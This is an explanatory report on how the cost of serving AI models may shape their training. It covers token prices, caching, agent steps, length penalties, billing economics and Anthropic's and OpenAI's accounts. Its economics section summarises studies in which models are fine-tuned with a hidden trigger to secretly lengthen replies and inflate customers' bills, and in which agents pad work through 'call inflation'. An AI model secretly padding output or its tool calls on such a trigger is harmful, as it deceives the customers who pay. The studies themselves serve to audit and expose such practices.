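# How the cost of running AI models shapes what they are trained to do

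## What an AI answer costs to serve and how that cost can reach training

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text, computer code or commands for other software. Training is expensive, but most of it is over before the public uses the model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money for every request, and the cost grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a reason to prefer models that write less, reason less and finish a task in fewer steps. They also have a reason to prefer models that reason longer, because longer reasoning often yields better answers, which customers pay for. It is an open question how much the cost of inference has shaped what developers train their models to do, and whether accuracy, honesty or thoroughness has suffered as a result.

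### Tokens and their prices

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puan English token at about three quarters of a word. Companies that sell access to their models by the token charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Bai, Huang and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) that this is because the model has to generate output one token at a time. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

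Much of the output never reaches the reader. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills it as output, although the customer cannot see it. At Astra's launch price, a visible reply of 200 tokens costs one cent, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it would add a dollar.

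Providers also discount input they have already processed. While a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token and uses them as it writes. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results. When the next request opens with exactly the same text, the provider loads them instead of repeating the computation, and bills those tokens as cached input. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists cached input at $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the ordinary rate, and cache writes, which store new text for the first time, at $12.50 per million. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the write rate replaces the ordinary input rate. If one word near the beginning of the prompt changes, the provider must process everything after it again.

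### What an agent's steps cost

Caching matters most for agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each round is an agent step, and at every step the software resends the whole conversation history.

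*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user's request took 8.8 calls to the model on average. The median request needed only one step after the first, but one in ten needed 20 or more.

To see how the length of a run affects its cost, suppose an agent starts from a 4,000-token prompt. At each step it writes 2,000 tokens and receives 2,000 tokens of tool results, so its context, the text the model can read, grows by 4,000 tokens per step. The model re-reads 4,000 cached tokens at the second step, 8,000 at the third, and 196,000 at the fiftieth. Over 50 steps, it re-reads 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49), or 4.9 million, cached tokens. At Astra's launch prices, runs of 50 and 25 steps compare as follows.

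| | 50 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens re-read | 4.9 million ($4.90) | 1.2 million ($1.20) |
| Tokens written | 100,000 ($5.00) | 50,000 ($2.50) |
| Total | $9.90 | $3.70 |

Halving the number of steps cuts the bill by 63%. The cost of writing falls by half, but the cost of re-reading falls by about three quarters because it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. These totals leave out the first reading of new text, which at the cache-write rate would add $2.50 to the longer run and $1.25 to the shorter one and reduce the saving to 60%. Writing less at each step saves less than taking fewer steps. If the agent kept all 50 steps but wrote 1,000 tokens at each instead of 2,000, the bill in the table would fall by about 37%. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, a cached token costs a twentieth of an ordinary input token, which makes long runs cheaper, but their cost still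 grows faster than the number of steps.

Real runs can come close to these quantities. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video game logic, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 52.5 steps per task, re-read 5.1 million cached tokens and wrote 74,000. Everyday use involves even more re-reading relative to writing. Zhu and colleagues found that, at list prices, cached re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost of their sessions, output 11.2% and new input the rest. The median step in their logs wrote 214 tokens on top of a history of about 119,000. The agent in the example writes more per step, so the example probably understates how much more a company or customer can save by cutting steps than by cutting words.

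Cutting tokens does not always save money. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran open models more than 20,000 times on software-repair tasks. One strategy they tested was hiding all but the latest ten tool outputs from the agent. If cached tokens cost as much as fresh ones, this cut costs by 19% and 25% for the two models in their main comparison. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it raised costs by 116% and 87%, because every deletion broke the match with the cached text. In one worked example, deleting 1,000 old tokens that have 5,000 newer ones after them saves money only if more than 45 further requests follow. The agents also tended to take more steps when information was missing.

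A customer's bill also differs from the provider's own serving cost, which companies seldom disclose. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used in one engineer's ten weeks with Claude Code, in which cached re-reading accounted for 94.8% of all tokens. It estimates that a typical request with about 153,000 cached tokens uses 3.7 watt-hours to consult the stored results, and would use a further 9.3 if the provider had to process the same text afresh. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's hardware, and nobody has checked their model against metered energy for contexts this long, so the figures show only that re-reading uses less energy than processing the text afresh and still costs the provider something. Customers who pay by the token cover that expense, but on a flat subscription the company does. Bai and colleagues observe that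 flat plans assume a typical user consumes a predictable and limited number of tokens, and that agents upset this assumption.

Customers can reduce their spending through a setting called reasoning effort, which on GPT-6 Astra runs from "low" to "max". The setting changes how many tokens the model uses but not the price per token. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the company's version, explains that the setting affects reasoning, tool calls and replies, and that at lower levels its Claude models make fewer tool calls and combine more operations into each. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, in long agent prompts. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort level.

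### How training can favor short output

The effort setting acts on a finished model, but cost could also affect how developers train the model after it has learned from text. A common method for this later training is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem and samples several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. A program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets one point and a wrong one gets none. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many problems.

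A reward for correct answers can substantially change how much a model writes, even though it doesn't measure length. If longer attempts reach the right answer more often during training, the model learns to write more. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason efficiently, attributes outputs of thousands of tokens to the lack of a training signal for concise reasoning.

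A length penalty supplies that signal by lowering the score of longer rollouts. Suppose two attempts both reach the right answer, one in 3,000 tokens and one in 1,000. A reward for correctness alone scores them equally, but adding a length penalty gives the shorter one a higher score. Over many such comparisons, the model shifts toward shorter rollouts. Developers can penalize tool calls or agent steps in the same way. The penalty can also discourage useful checks, because a token count doesn't distinguish them from repetition. Some developers therefore weaken the penalty where extra length is likely to be useful. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on correct rollouts weakens as the model's success rate on a problem falls, which leaves more room for reasoning on hard problems.

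### Where cost can act

Cost can affect what a user sees through six factors: the size of the model, the training data, the training reward, the effort setting, the system prompt and routing. The first three change the trained model, while the last three change only how a company runs it after training.

A smaller model needs less computation per token, so it saves the company money every time it is used, though it is usually somewhat less capable. Training data can also affect cost, because a model trained on short reasoning traces will tend to write short ones. Besides length penalties, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* lists methods that prune or otherwise shorten these traces.

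The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation, and the company can add a sentence to it requesting brief replies. Anthropic recommends using the prompt to shorten Claude Opus 5's replies, because lower effort reduces the model's reasoning without reliably shortening the visible reply. A user who judges by the length of replies could therefore miss a large cut in reasoning. Routing, which means sending a request to a cheaper model, can save a lot. On OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers, a million output tokens cost $50 on GPT-6 Astra, $10 on GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 on GPT-6 Luna.

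From outside, a change in settings can look like a change in training. Anthropic's earlier Opus models ran at high effort by default, and Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium. A customer who switched to it without choosing an effort level would get lower effort, and might attribute any drop in thoroughness to training. But the effect of an effort setting can also depend on training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an earlier DeepSeek model family, describes three effort modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context limit. Choosing a lower mode doesn't change the weights, but the model behaves as it does in that mode because it was trained with a length penalty.

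### Three claims to keep apart

When users complain that a model has become lazy, or companies advertise it as efficient, they may be making up to three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that the model is more concise, that training made it more concise, and that the motive was to reduce costs.

Comparing how concise models are means counting the tokens or steps each one uses on the same tasks under the same settings. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 500 software problems and found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that all the models solved, so the gap did not come from some models attempting harder work. Using more tokens also did not reliably improve results. When the same model tried a problem four times, accuracy rose modestly from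 the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, while the most expensive runs showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This suggests that a concise model is not necessarily careless, but token counts alone cannot explain why GPT-5 uses fewer tokens.

To show that training is the cause, researchers have to start from one model and vary the reward. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports such a comparison for a model that generates queries for a recommendation system. With a reward for quality alone, the quality score rose from 65.5% to 73.2% and the median chain of thought grew from 52 to 62 tokens. With a simple length penalty added, the chain of thought at first shrank to 6 tokens with little loss of quality. As training continued, the model almost stopped writing one, and quality ended at 64.8%, below the initial 65.5%. Both runs used the same starting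 model and the same amount of training, so the difference in results comes from the reward.

Proof that training shortened a model's outputs doesn't show that developers wanted to save money. They may want short outputs because users dislike waiting or because long ones destabilize training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty served largely to keep training stable, because without it responses grew until they exploded in length. Training can also shorten outputs when nobody set out to save money. In the same experiments, responses shrank almost to nothing under a standard method that rewarded only the final outcome.

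The best evidence of developers' motives is usually what they say or write. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a launch post for business customers, says the company "trained" the model "to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries" and that this lowers the cost per task. OpenAI did not describe the method. The advertised saving goes to customers who pay by the token, and the statement does not show whether OpenAI also had its own serving costs in mind.

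## Economic theory on when shorter outputs pay

When training makes a model finish a task in fewer tokens, the company's pricing determines who gets the saving. A customer who pays by the token gets a smaller bill and the company takes in less revenue, while a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same and the company keeps the saving. The same change in training can therefore raise profit on one product and lower it on another.

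### Billing by the token and by the month

Under per-token billing, the company's profit on a task is (p − c) × T, where p is the price per token, c is the cost of generating each token and T is the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company charges $50 per million output tokens and spends $10 per million to generate them. Its profit on a task of 10,000 tokens is $0.40. If training cuts the task to 6,000 tokens, the profit falls to $0.24, and the company has to sell two-thirds more tasks to make the same total profit.

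The result changes if customers compare the price of finished tasks. Suppose they will still pay $0.50 for this one. The company can then charge about $83 per million tokens for the more concise model, spend $0.06 on each task instead of $0.10, and make a profit of $0.44.

Limited capacity also changes the result. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, notes that a token gets cheaper to produce as providers use their hardware more fully, but the amount of hardware sets a hard limit. A company with more demand than it can serve can sell the tokens it saves on one task to another customer. It still earns $40 per million tokens, and the same machines complete two-thirds more tasks.

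Under a flat subscription, profit per subscriber is the fee minus the cost of generating that subscriber's tokens, c × T, so every extra token reduces profit. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses 500,000 output tokens, which cost the company $5 to generate, leaving a profit of $15. Cutting tokens by 40% saves $2 and raises the profit to $17. Before the cut, 100 subscribers produced $1,500 in profit, and after it about 88 produce the same amount. The cut therefore raises total profit unless more than about 12% of subscribers leave because of it.

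| How the company sells | Profit before | Profit after a 40% cut in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| By the token, price per token unchanged | $0.40 per task | $0.24 per task |
| By the token, price per task unchanged | $0.40 per task | $0.44 per task |
| Flat $20 subscription | $15 per month | $17 per month |

Shorter outputs save more on heavy users than on the average subscriber. A subscriber who uses 3 million tokens a month costs $30 to serve, so the company loses $10. The same cut turns that loss into a $2 profit, and if the subscriber leaves in annoyance, the company is still $10 better off than before. Free users pay no fee, so their tokens are a pure cost unless they later subscribe or the company earns money from advertising. When capacity is short, the saving is larger than the serving cost alone, because the company could sell the 200,000 tokens saved on the average subscriber for $10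 to customers who pay by the token. A company can also get these savings without retraining a model, by capping how much each subscriber uses.

Researchers who design length penalties cite cost as a reason for their work. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) warn that high inference costs can force even a large technology company to operate at a loss to match a competitor's offering. They also mention faster replies and lower carbon emissions, which would favor shorter reasoning under any form of billing.

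### How providers choose the amount of computation

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares metered and fixed-price billing in a formal model with three parties: a user, a company that sells an AI model's answers, and a cloud provider that runs the AI model. For each request, the suppliers generate either one or eight candidate answers and deliver the first that passes a set of screening tests. With metered billing, the user pays for every candidate. The fixed price is the average of the two metered bills, regardless of how many candidates are generated.

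The cost and accuracy figures came from 106 programming tasks. When the system handled one task at a time, generating eight candidates instead of one multiplied the bill by about eight but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0. For the open model Qwen3.8 with its reasoning turned off, and with revenue split equally between the two suppliers, metered billing led them to generate eight candidates and a fixed price led them to generate one. The fixed price has this effect only on a supplier that bears the extra cost, such as a model company that pays its cloud provider by the hour. A model company that pays nothing for extra computation has no preference.

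Neither metered nor fixed-price billing is always better for society. In one run, the eight-candidate service delivered 19 more correct answers than the one-candidate service, but also 8 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs the user $1 and delay doesn't matter, the extra candidates are worth their cost only to users who value a correct answer at more than about 52 cents. Metered billing leads to too much computation for users who value it less, while a fixed price leads to too little for users who value it more.

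Competition between providers may not correct the excess. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which several providers each choose how much computation to spend on a query, and users choose the provider that offers the most quality for the price. In its introductory example, two providers each charge 25% more than their costs, and a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. Provider A can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. After paying, the user is left with about $1.09 of value in the cheaper mode and $0.55 in the more expensive one. Provider B can leave the user with at most $0.38, so the user picks A in either case. A chooses the more expensive mode because it earns 25 cents there and only 6 cents in the cheaper one, even though the cheaper mode would leave A and the user with $0.35 more in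 total.

More generally, if users always pick the best value, the leading provider uses as much computation as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. A strong rival therefore limits the excess computation. In the example, if B could offer more than $0.55 of value, A would have to return to the cheap mode.

This result depends on the assumption that more computation always brings more profit per query. That is true when a provider sells tokens above cost, but under a flat fee, extra computation lowers profit. The evidence is also weaker for reasoning than for other uses of computation. In one simulated market, nine small models without long reasoning answered grade-school math problems by generating up to 64 answers and choosing the best. The total benefit to users and providers ended 16% below the best attainable. In a market of three reasoning models, the gap was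 about 0.6%. Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price, and the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's offer. The auction cut the number of answers per query from 16 to 2 in the first market but did not change the level of reasoning in the second.

### Charging for tokens that add nothing

Per-token billing can also reward a provider for overstating how many tokens it generated. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) analyze this incentive in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so if a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", a dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge. They assume that the user values only the text and cannot observe how the model produced it. The provider's cost depends on the tokens it generated and its revenue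 on the tokens it reports, so reporting more tokens increases its profit.

Requiring providers to disclose the probabilities behind each token would make this kind of overcharging harder, because a strange split of the text would look implausible. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the plausible split with the most tokens is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A simple shortcut still let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% for one small Llama model with loose sampling settings, and by 0.28% with tighter ones. Competition can make the problem worse. A provider that advertises a 20% lower price and reports 25% more tokens earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and its lower price attracts more customers.

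The proposed remedy is to charge by the character, since the number of characters doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. That would remove the reward for misreporting, but a provider would still earn more from longer text. Misreporting doesn't change the model's output, so it gives a company no reason to train a model to write more or less.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen replies. On four open models, each method increased the average output more than tenfold, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. One method was to train the models further so that they gave long replies whenever the provider added a hidden trigger. Accuracy with this method was 77.3%, compared with 77.9% for the unaltered models, but a model acting as judge rated only 25% of the replies as natural.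 With a hidden instruction in the system prompt, it rated 97% as natural. A provider that wanted longer replies would therefore have little reason to retrain the model to produce them.

Chen and colleagues also audited 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models and found a pattern consistent with deliberate lengthening in 7 of them. They could not see how the services were set up, so they do not treat this as proof that any service lengthened its outputs on purpose. Because the services were third-party sellers, the result also has little bearing on how OpenAI trains its models.

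### Losses that customers cannot see

Customers can punish a company for careless answers only if they notice the carelessness. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality a buyer has trouble judging even afterward, such as a car repair. Feng and Stiller apply this idea to hidden model computation. When a coding agent skips a test, the user may receive a program that appears to work. Any bug may surface weeks later, if at all, and the user may never connect it to the missing test.

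In the subscriber example, suppose the 40% cut lowers quality enough that 20% of subscribers would leave if they noticed. If all of them notice, the company loses money. If only half do, 10% leave and the cut is profitable. The company breaks even if about 59% of them notice. Subscribers can easily see that a reply is shorter but not that a check is missing, so a company charging flat fees risks fewer departures by cutting hidden reasoning and checks than by cutting the visible reply.

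Under per-token billing, the same lack of information makes excess hard to detect. Customers who cannot read a model's reasoning tokens cannot tell useful work from padding, and *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing hidden reasoning, reports that these tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more. Agents could also pad their work with unnecessary calls to models or tools, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) terms "call inflation". Outside audits help only to a degree because the auditor often has to rely on evidence that the provider supplies or influences, as *Token Inflation* (2026) points out.

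Public benchmarks and customers' own tests give providers some reason to maintain quality. *Test-Time Compute Games* in effect assumes that these tests work well, since the users it describes choose providers based on their average quality. But a benchmark that scores only final answers would not detect that a model had skipped a check if its answer was still right.

### The cost of long rollouts during training

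Developers also have a reason to shorten outputs regardless of how they sell the model, because they pay for every rollout in reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (2025), a study of how to speed up this kind of training, found that with a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout, generation took up 91% of training time for a math model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took up over 95%. Rollouts also get longer as training proceeds. In one run, the average grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

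In the usual setup, the software cannot update the weights until every rollout is complete, so a few very long ones can hold up the rest. In the same study, the first processor to finish its share sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that generation will take up an even larger share of training time when developers train agents, because agents' rollouts are longer.

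The share of training time spent generating outputs varies between systems. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90% of the time per training step, but found 49% and 58% in its own tests. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each step, or 62%. At that share, halving the generation time would shorten the whole step by about 31%. Better handling of the slowest rollouts is another way to save this time, and it cut generation time by 34% in the same test.

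To save on training, a developer has to penalize length earlier than it would to save only on serving. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both timings on logic puzzles in *Shorten After You're Right*. When they rewarded only correctness and format, rollouts averaged 1,477 tokens over training, and the finished model used 2,632. Adding a length penalty in a later stage cut the finished model's use to 763 tokens, but the developer had already paid for the long rollouts of the main stage. Their own method applies the penalty during the main stage, but only to correct answers and only while accuracy is stable. With it, rollouts averaged 889 tokens, the finished model used 535, and accuracy was higher than without the penalty.

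A company that cares only about serving cost can therefore wait until a model has learned to solve problems before shortening its answers. One that also wants cheaper training has to shorten them while the model is still learning, which is risky. When Yuan and colleagues applied a common length penalty from the start, outputs soon became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell.

### Smaller models that write more

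Serving cost influenced the design of language models before long reasoning became common, mainly through their size. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, or weights. Training on a token takes about six, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and later processes D′ tokens for users therefore needs about

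6ND + 2ND′

operations over its lifetime. Both terms grow with N, so a smaller model saves computation in training and in use. To match the quality of a larger one, however, it has to train on more data, which raises D.

The best-known rule for balancing model size and training data is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It counts only the cost of training, and developers often summarize it as 20 training tokens per parameter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running the model and looked for the cheapest model of a given quality. They measured quality by how well a model predicts text, and assumed that developers can forecast demand and that models of equal quality attract the same demand whatever their size.

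In one of their examples, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data can reach the same quality. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² operations in use but needs about 0.7 × 10²² more in training, a net saving of 17% of total operations over the model's lifetime. The saving grows with heavier use. For a 30-billion-parameter model expected to process 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters, trains on 2.84 times as much data and saves 28%.

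Counting operations understates the effect on cost, because hardware works much less efficiently when it generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that hardware runs at 50% of its peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 2 trillion tokens of demand, the alternative with the fewest operations would save about 1% of them, but the alternative with the lowest cost would be about a quarter cheaper. They also trained 47 small models to check whether quality keeps improving with longer training. It did, up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, though more slowly than the standard formula predicts when fitted only to shorter runs.

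*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) writes D′, the lifetime number of tokens, as the number of requests multiplied by the tokens per request. If a model starts to reason at ten times the length, D′ grows about tenfold even with no new customers, and the case for a smaller model becomes stronger. The formula also implies that a company can save as much on serving by halving the tokens per request as by halving the number of parameters.

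Using a smaller model can even make it worthwhile to generate more text. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the same computing budget per query, so smaller models could make more attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If the small model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of producing at least one success. After fitting their formulas to 106 models, Roberts and colleagues concluded that the best model under such a budget is much smaller, and trained for much longer, than one chosen by the Chinchilla rule.

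Their test models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to leading models is a large extrapolation. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps a user only if something can pick out the correct one, such as a test that a program must pass. The formulas count separate attempts, not the length of a single chain of thought. Even so, they show that pressure to save on inference need not lead to shorter output, because a company may save more with a small model that writes a great deal than with a large one that writes little.

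### One model sold in several ways

Many companies sell the same trained model both by the token and by subscription. In the invented example, a 40% cut in tokens raises the company's profit by $2 a month for each subscriber and lowers it by $0.16 for each task sold by the token. If prices and customer numbers stay the same, the cut lowers total profit once the company sells more than about 12 such tasks a month per subscriber. The company can avoid this conflict by training one model and running it at lower effort for subscribers. Billing would then affect the model's settings but not its weights.

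Theory alone cannot show which force is stronger at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company, because that depends on what a token costs the company to generate, how its sales divide between the two kinds of billing, whether it has spare capacity, and how many customers would leave over a decline they may not notice. Feng and Stiller, like *Test-Time Compute Games*, had to assume some of these quantities and estimate others from open models. Both analyses also treat the trained model as given, so their results concern how much computation a provider uses to run a finished model. They apply only by extension to what a developer trains the next model to do.

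## Prices, company accounts and measured token use

Some of these quantities became public in late 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its accounts show that computing is its largest expense, but that less than a third of the computing it paid for in the first half of the year went to serving customers. There is less evidence on tokens per task, but OpenAI's recent models seem to need fewer tokens than earlier ones for the same work, while customers buy far more tokens in total.

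### Prices per token

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their list prices during 2026, and OpenAI made its steepest cuts on its smallest models. The table gives standard rates in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first.

| Model line | Earlier price | Latest price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra (most capable) | $10 / $50 (GPT-6) | $8 / $40 (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6, promotional) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6 and GPT-6.2) |
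| OpenAI Terra | $2.50 / $15, then $2 / $12 from July 30 (GPT-5.6) | $1 / $5 (GPT-6.1) |
| OpenAI Luna (cheapest) | $1 / $6, then $0.20 / $1.20 from July 30 (GPT-5.6) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6) |
| Anthropic Fable (most capable) | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | $8 / $40 (Fable 5.2) |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced July price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. By the time OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna on its enterprise rate card, the output price of its cheapest line was 92% below the pre-July level. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their top models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input and output prices of $8 and $40, matching those for GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's price list. Among Anthropic's cheaper models, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20 and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research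 firm Sacra.

The price of cached input fell further than the headline rates. It costs $0.40 per million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $1 on GPT-6 Astra, and $0.20 on Fable 5.2. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the 50-step run in the earlier example costs $5.96 instead of $9.90 for the same number of tokens. Cheaper caching also narrows the advantage of taking fewer steps over writing less at each step. Halving the number of steps now saves 58% instead of 63%, and halving what the agent writes at each step saves 42% instead of about 37%. On Fable 5.2, the two savings are 55% and 45%.

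Some steps carry a separate fee. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search, the same price as 250 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. It also charges for the text that the search returns. An agent that skips a search saves its user this money whether or not the search was needed.

A list price is a poor guide to what a token costs the company. OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency gains in its models and the systems that run them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the company's kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Neither improvement requires a model to write less. But OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged and cut Luna's by 80%, so the price cuts did not simply follow the 20% saving.

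The price of a token also depends on how quickly the customer needs it. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $24 for background work that can wait up to eight hours, and $120 in the fastest mode, rising to $240 in March 2027. These price differences suggest computing capacity is worth more when demand is high. If so, shorter outputs save the company most at busy times.

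### Anthropic's computing costs

Anthropic added its July to September results to its filing on November 2, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. Revenue grew more slowly, and an operating profit turned into a loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation, mainly $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

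The table combines the reported totals with figures derived from Sacra's summary of the filing. The computing line covers research and training as well as serving customers.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
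| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's computing costs used to be much higher relative to its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure.

Only part of this spending depends on how much the models write for customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development took most of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. That puts serving costs below $3.0 billion, or about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If shorter outputs had reduced serving costs by a fifth, Anthropic would have saved at most $0.6 billion. That is less than 4% of its revenue for the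 period, but it would have offset most of its $693 million operating loss.

Research and development, the larger share, includes the cost of training. If Anthropic trains its models like the systems described earlier, shorter rollouts could save the company a good deal of money before a model reaches customers.

An average also understates what a token costs when capacity is short. Anthropic says its short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, about half of its computing bill for the quarter. A company in that position can rent less of its most expensive hardware when token use falls. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term capacity.

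The position could reverse as long-term contracts make up more of Anthropic's computing costs. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with computing expenses of $39 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Customers have committed much less to Anthropic, whose contracted but unrecorded revenue stood at $13.8 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows, because customers can leave at any time. If machines sat idle, Anthropic would still have to pay for them, so it would save little by generating fewer tokens and would have more reason to sell additional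 ones.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage. This also weakens the case for cutting tokens, because a more concise model can reduce that revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, these customers brought in 79% of revenue and subscribers 21%.

### OpenAI's accounts

The best available figures for OpenAI are older and come from its audited accounts for 2025. The journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of the spending, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing capacity.

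Microsoft also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is what OpenAI spent to deliver its products. This suggests that serving users was expensive, but the totals do not separate inference from training, and payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing. The accounts predate the price cuts and efficiency gains of 2026.

OpenAI probably has a stronger reason than Anthropic to limit the tokens it uses on free users. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each week in August 2026, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has tested ads in the free version.

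### Tokens and cost per task

Cost per task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so it can fall because a model uses fewer tokens or because the price drops. Comparisons between models with the same prices are the most useful for showing whether models use fewer tokens.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis made one such comparison with its Coding Agent Index, a set of programming tests. Willison quotes its finding that GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score. Both models have the same prices, $10 and $50 per million tokens, so most of the difference probably comes from the number of tokens. But the two companies split text into tokens differently and may also discount cached input differently. If one company's method split the same text into 20% more tokens, its model would look 20% wordier and cost 20% more.

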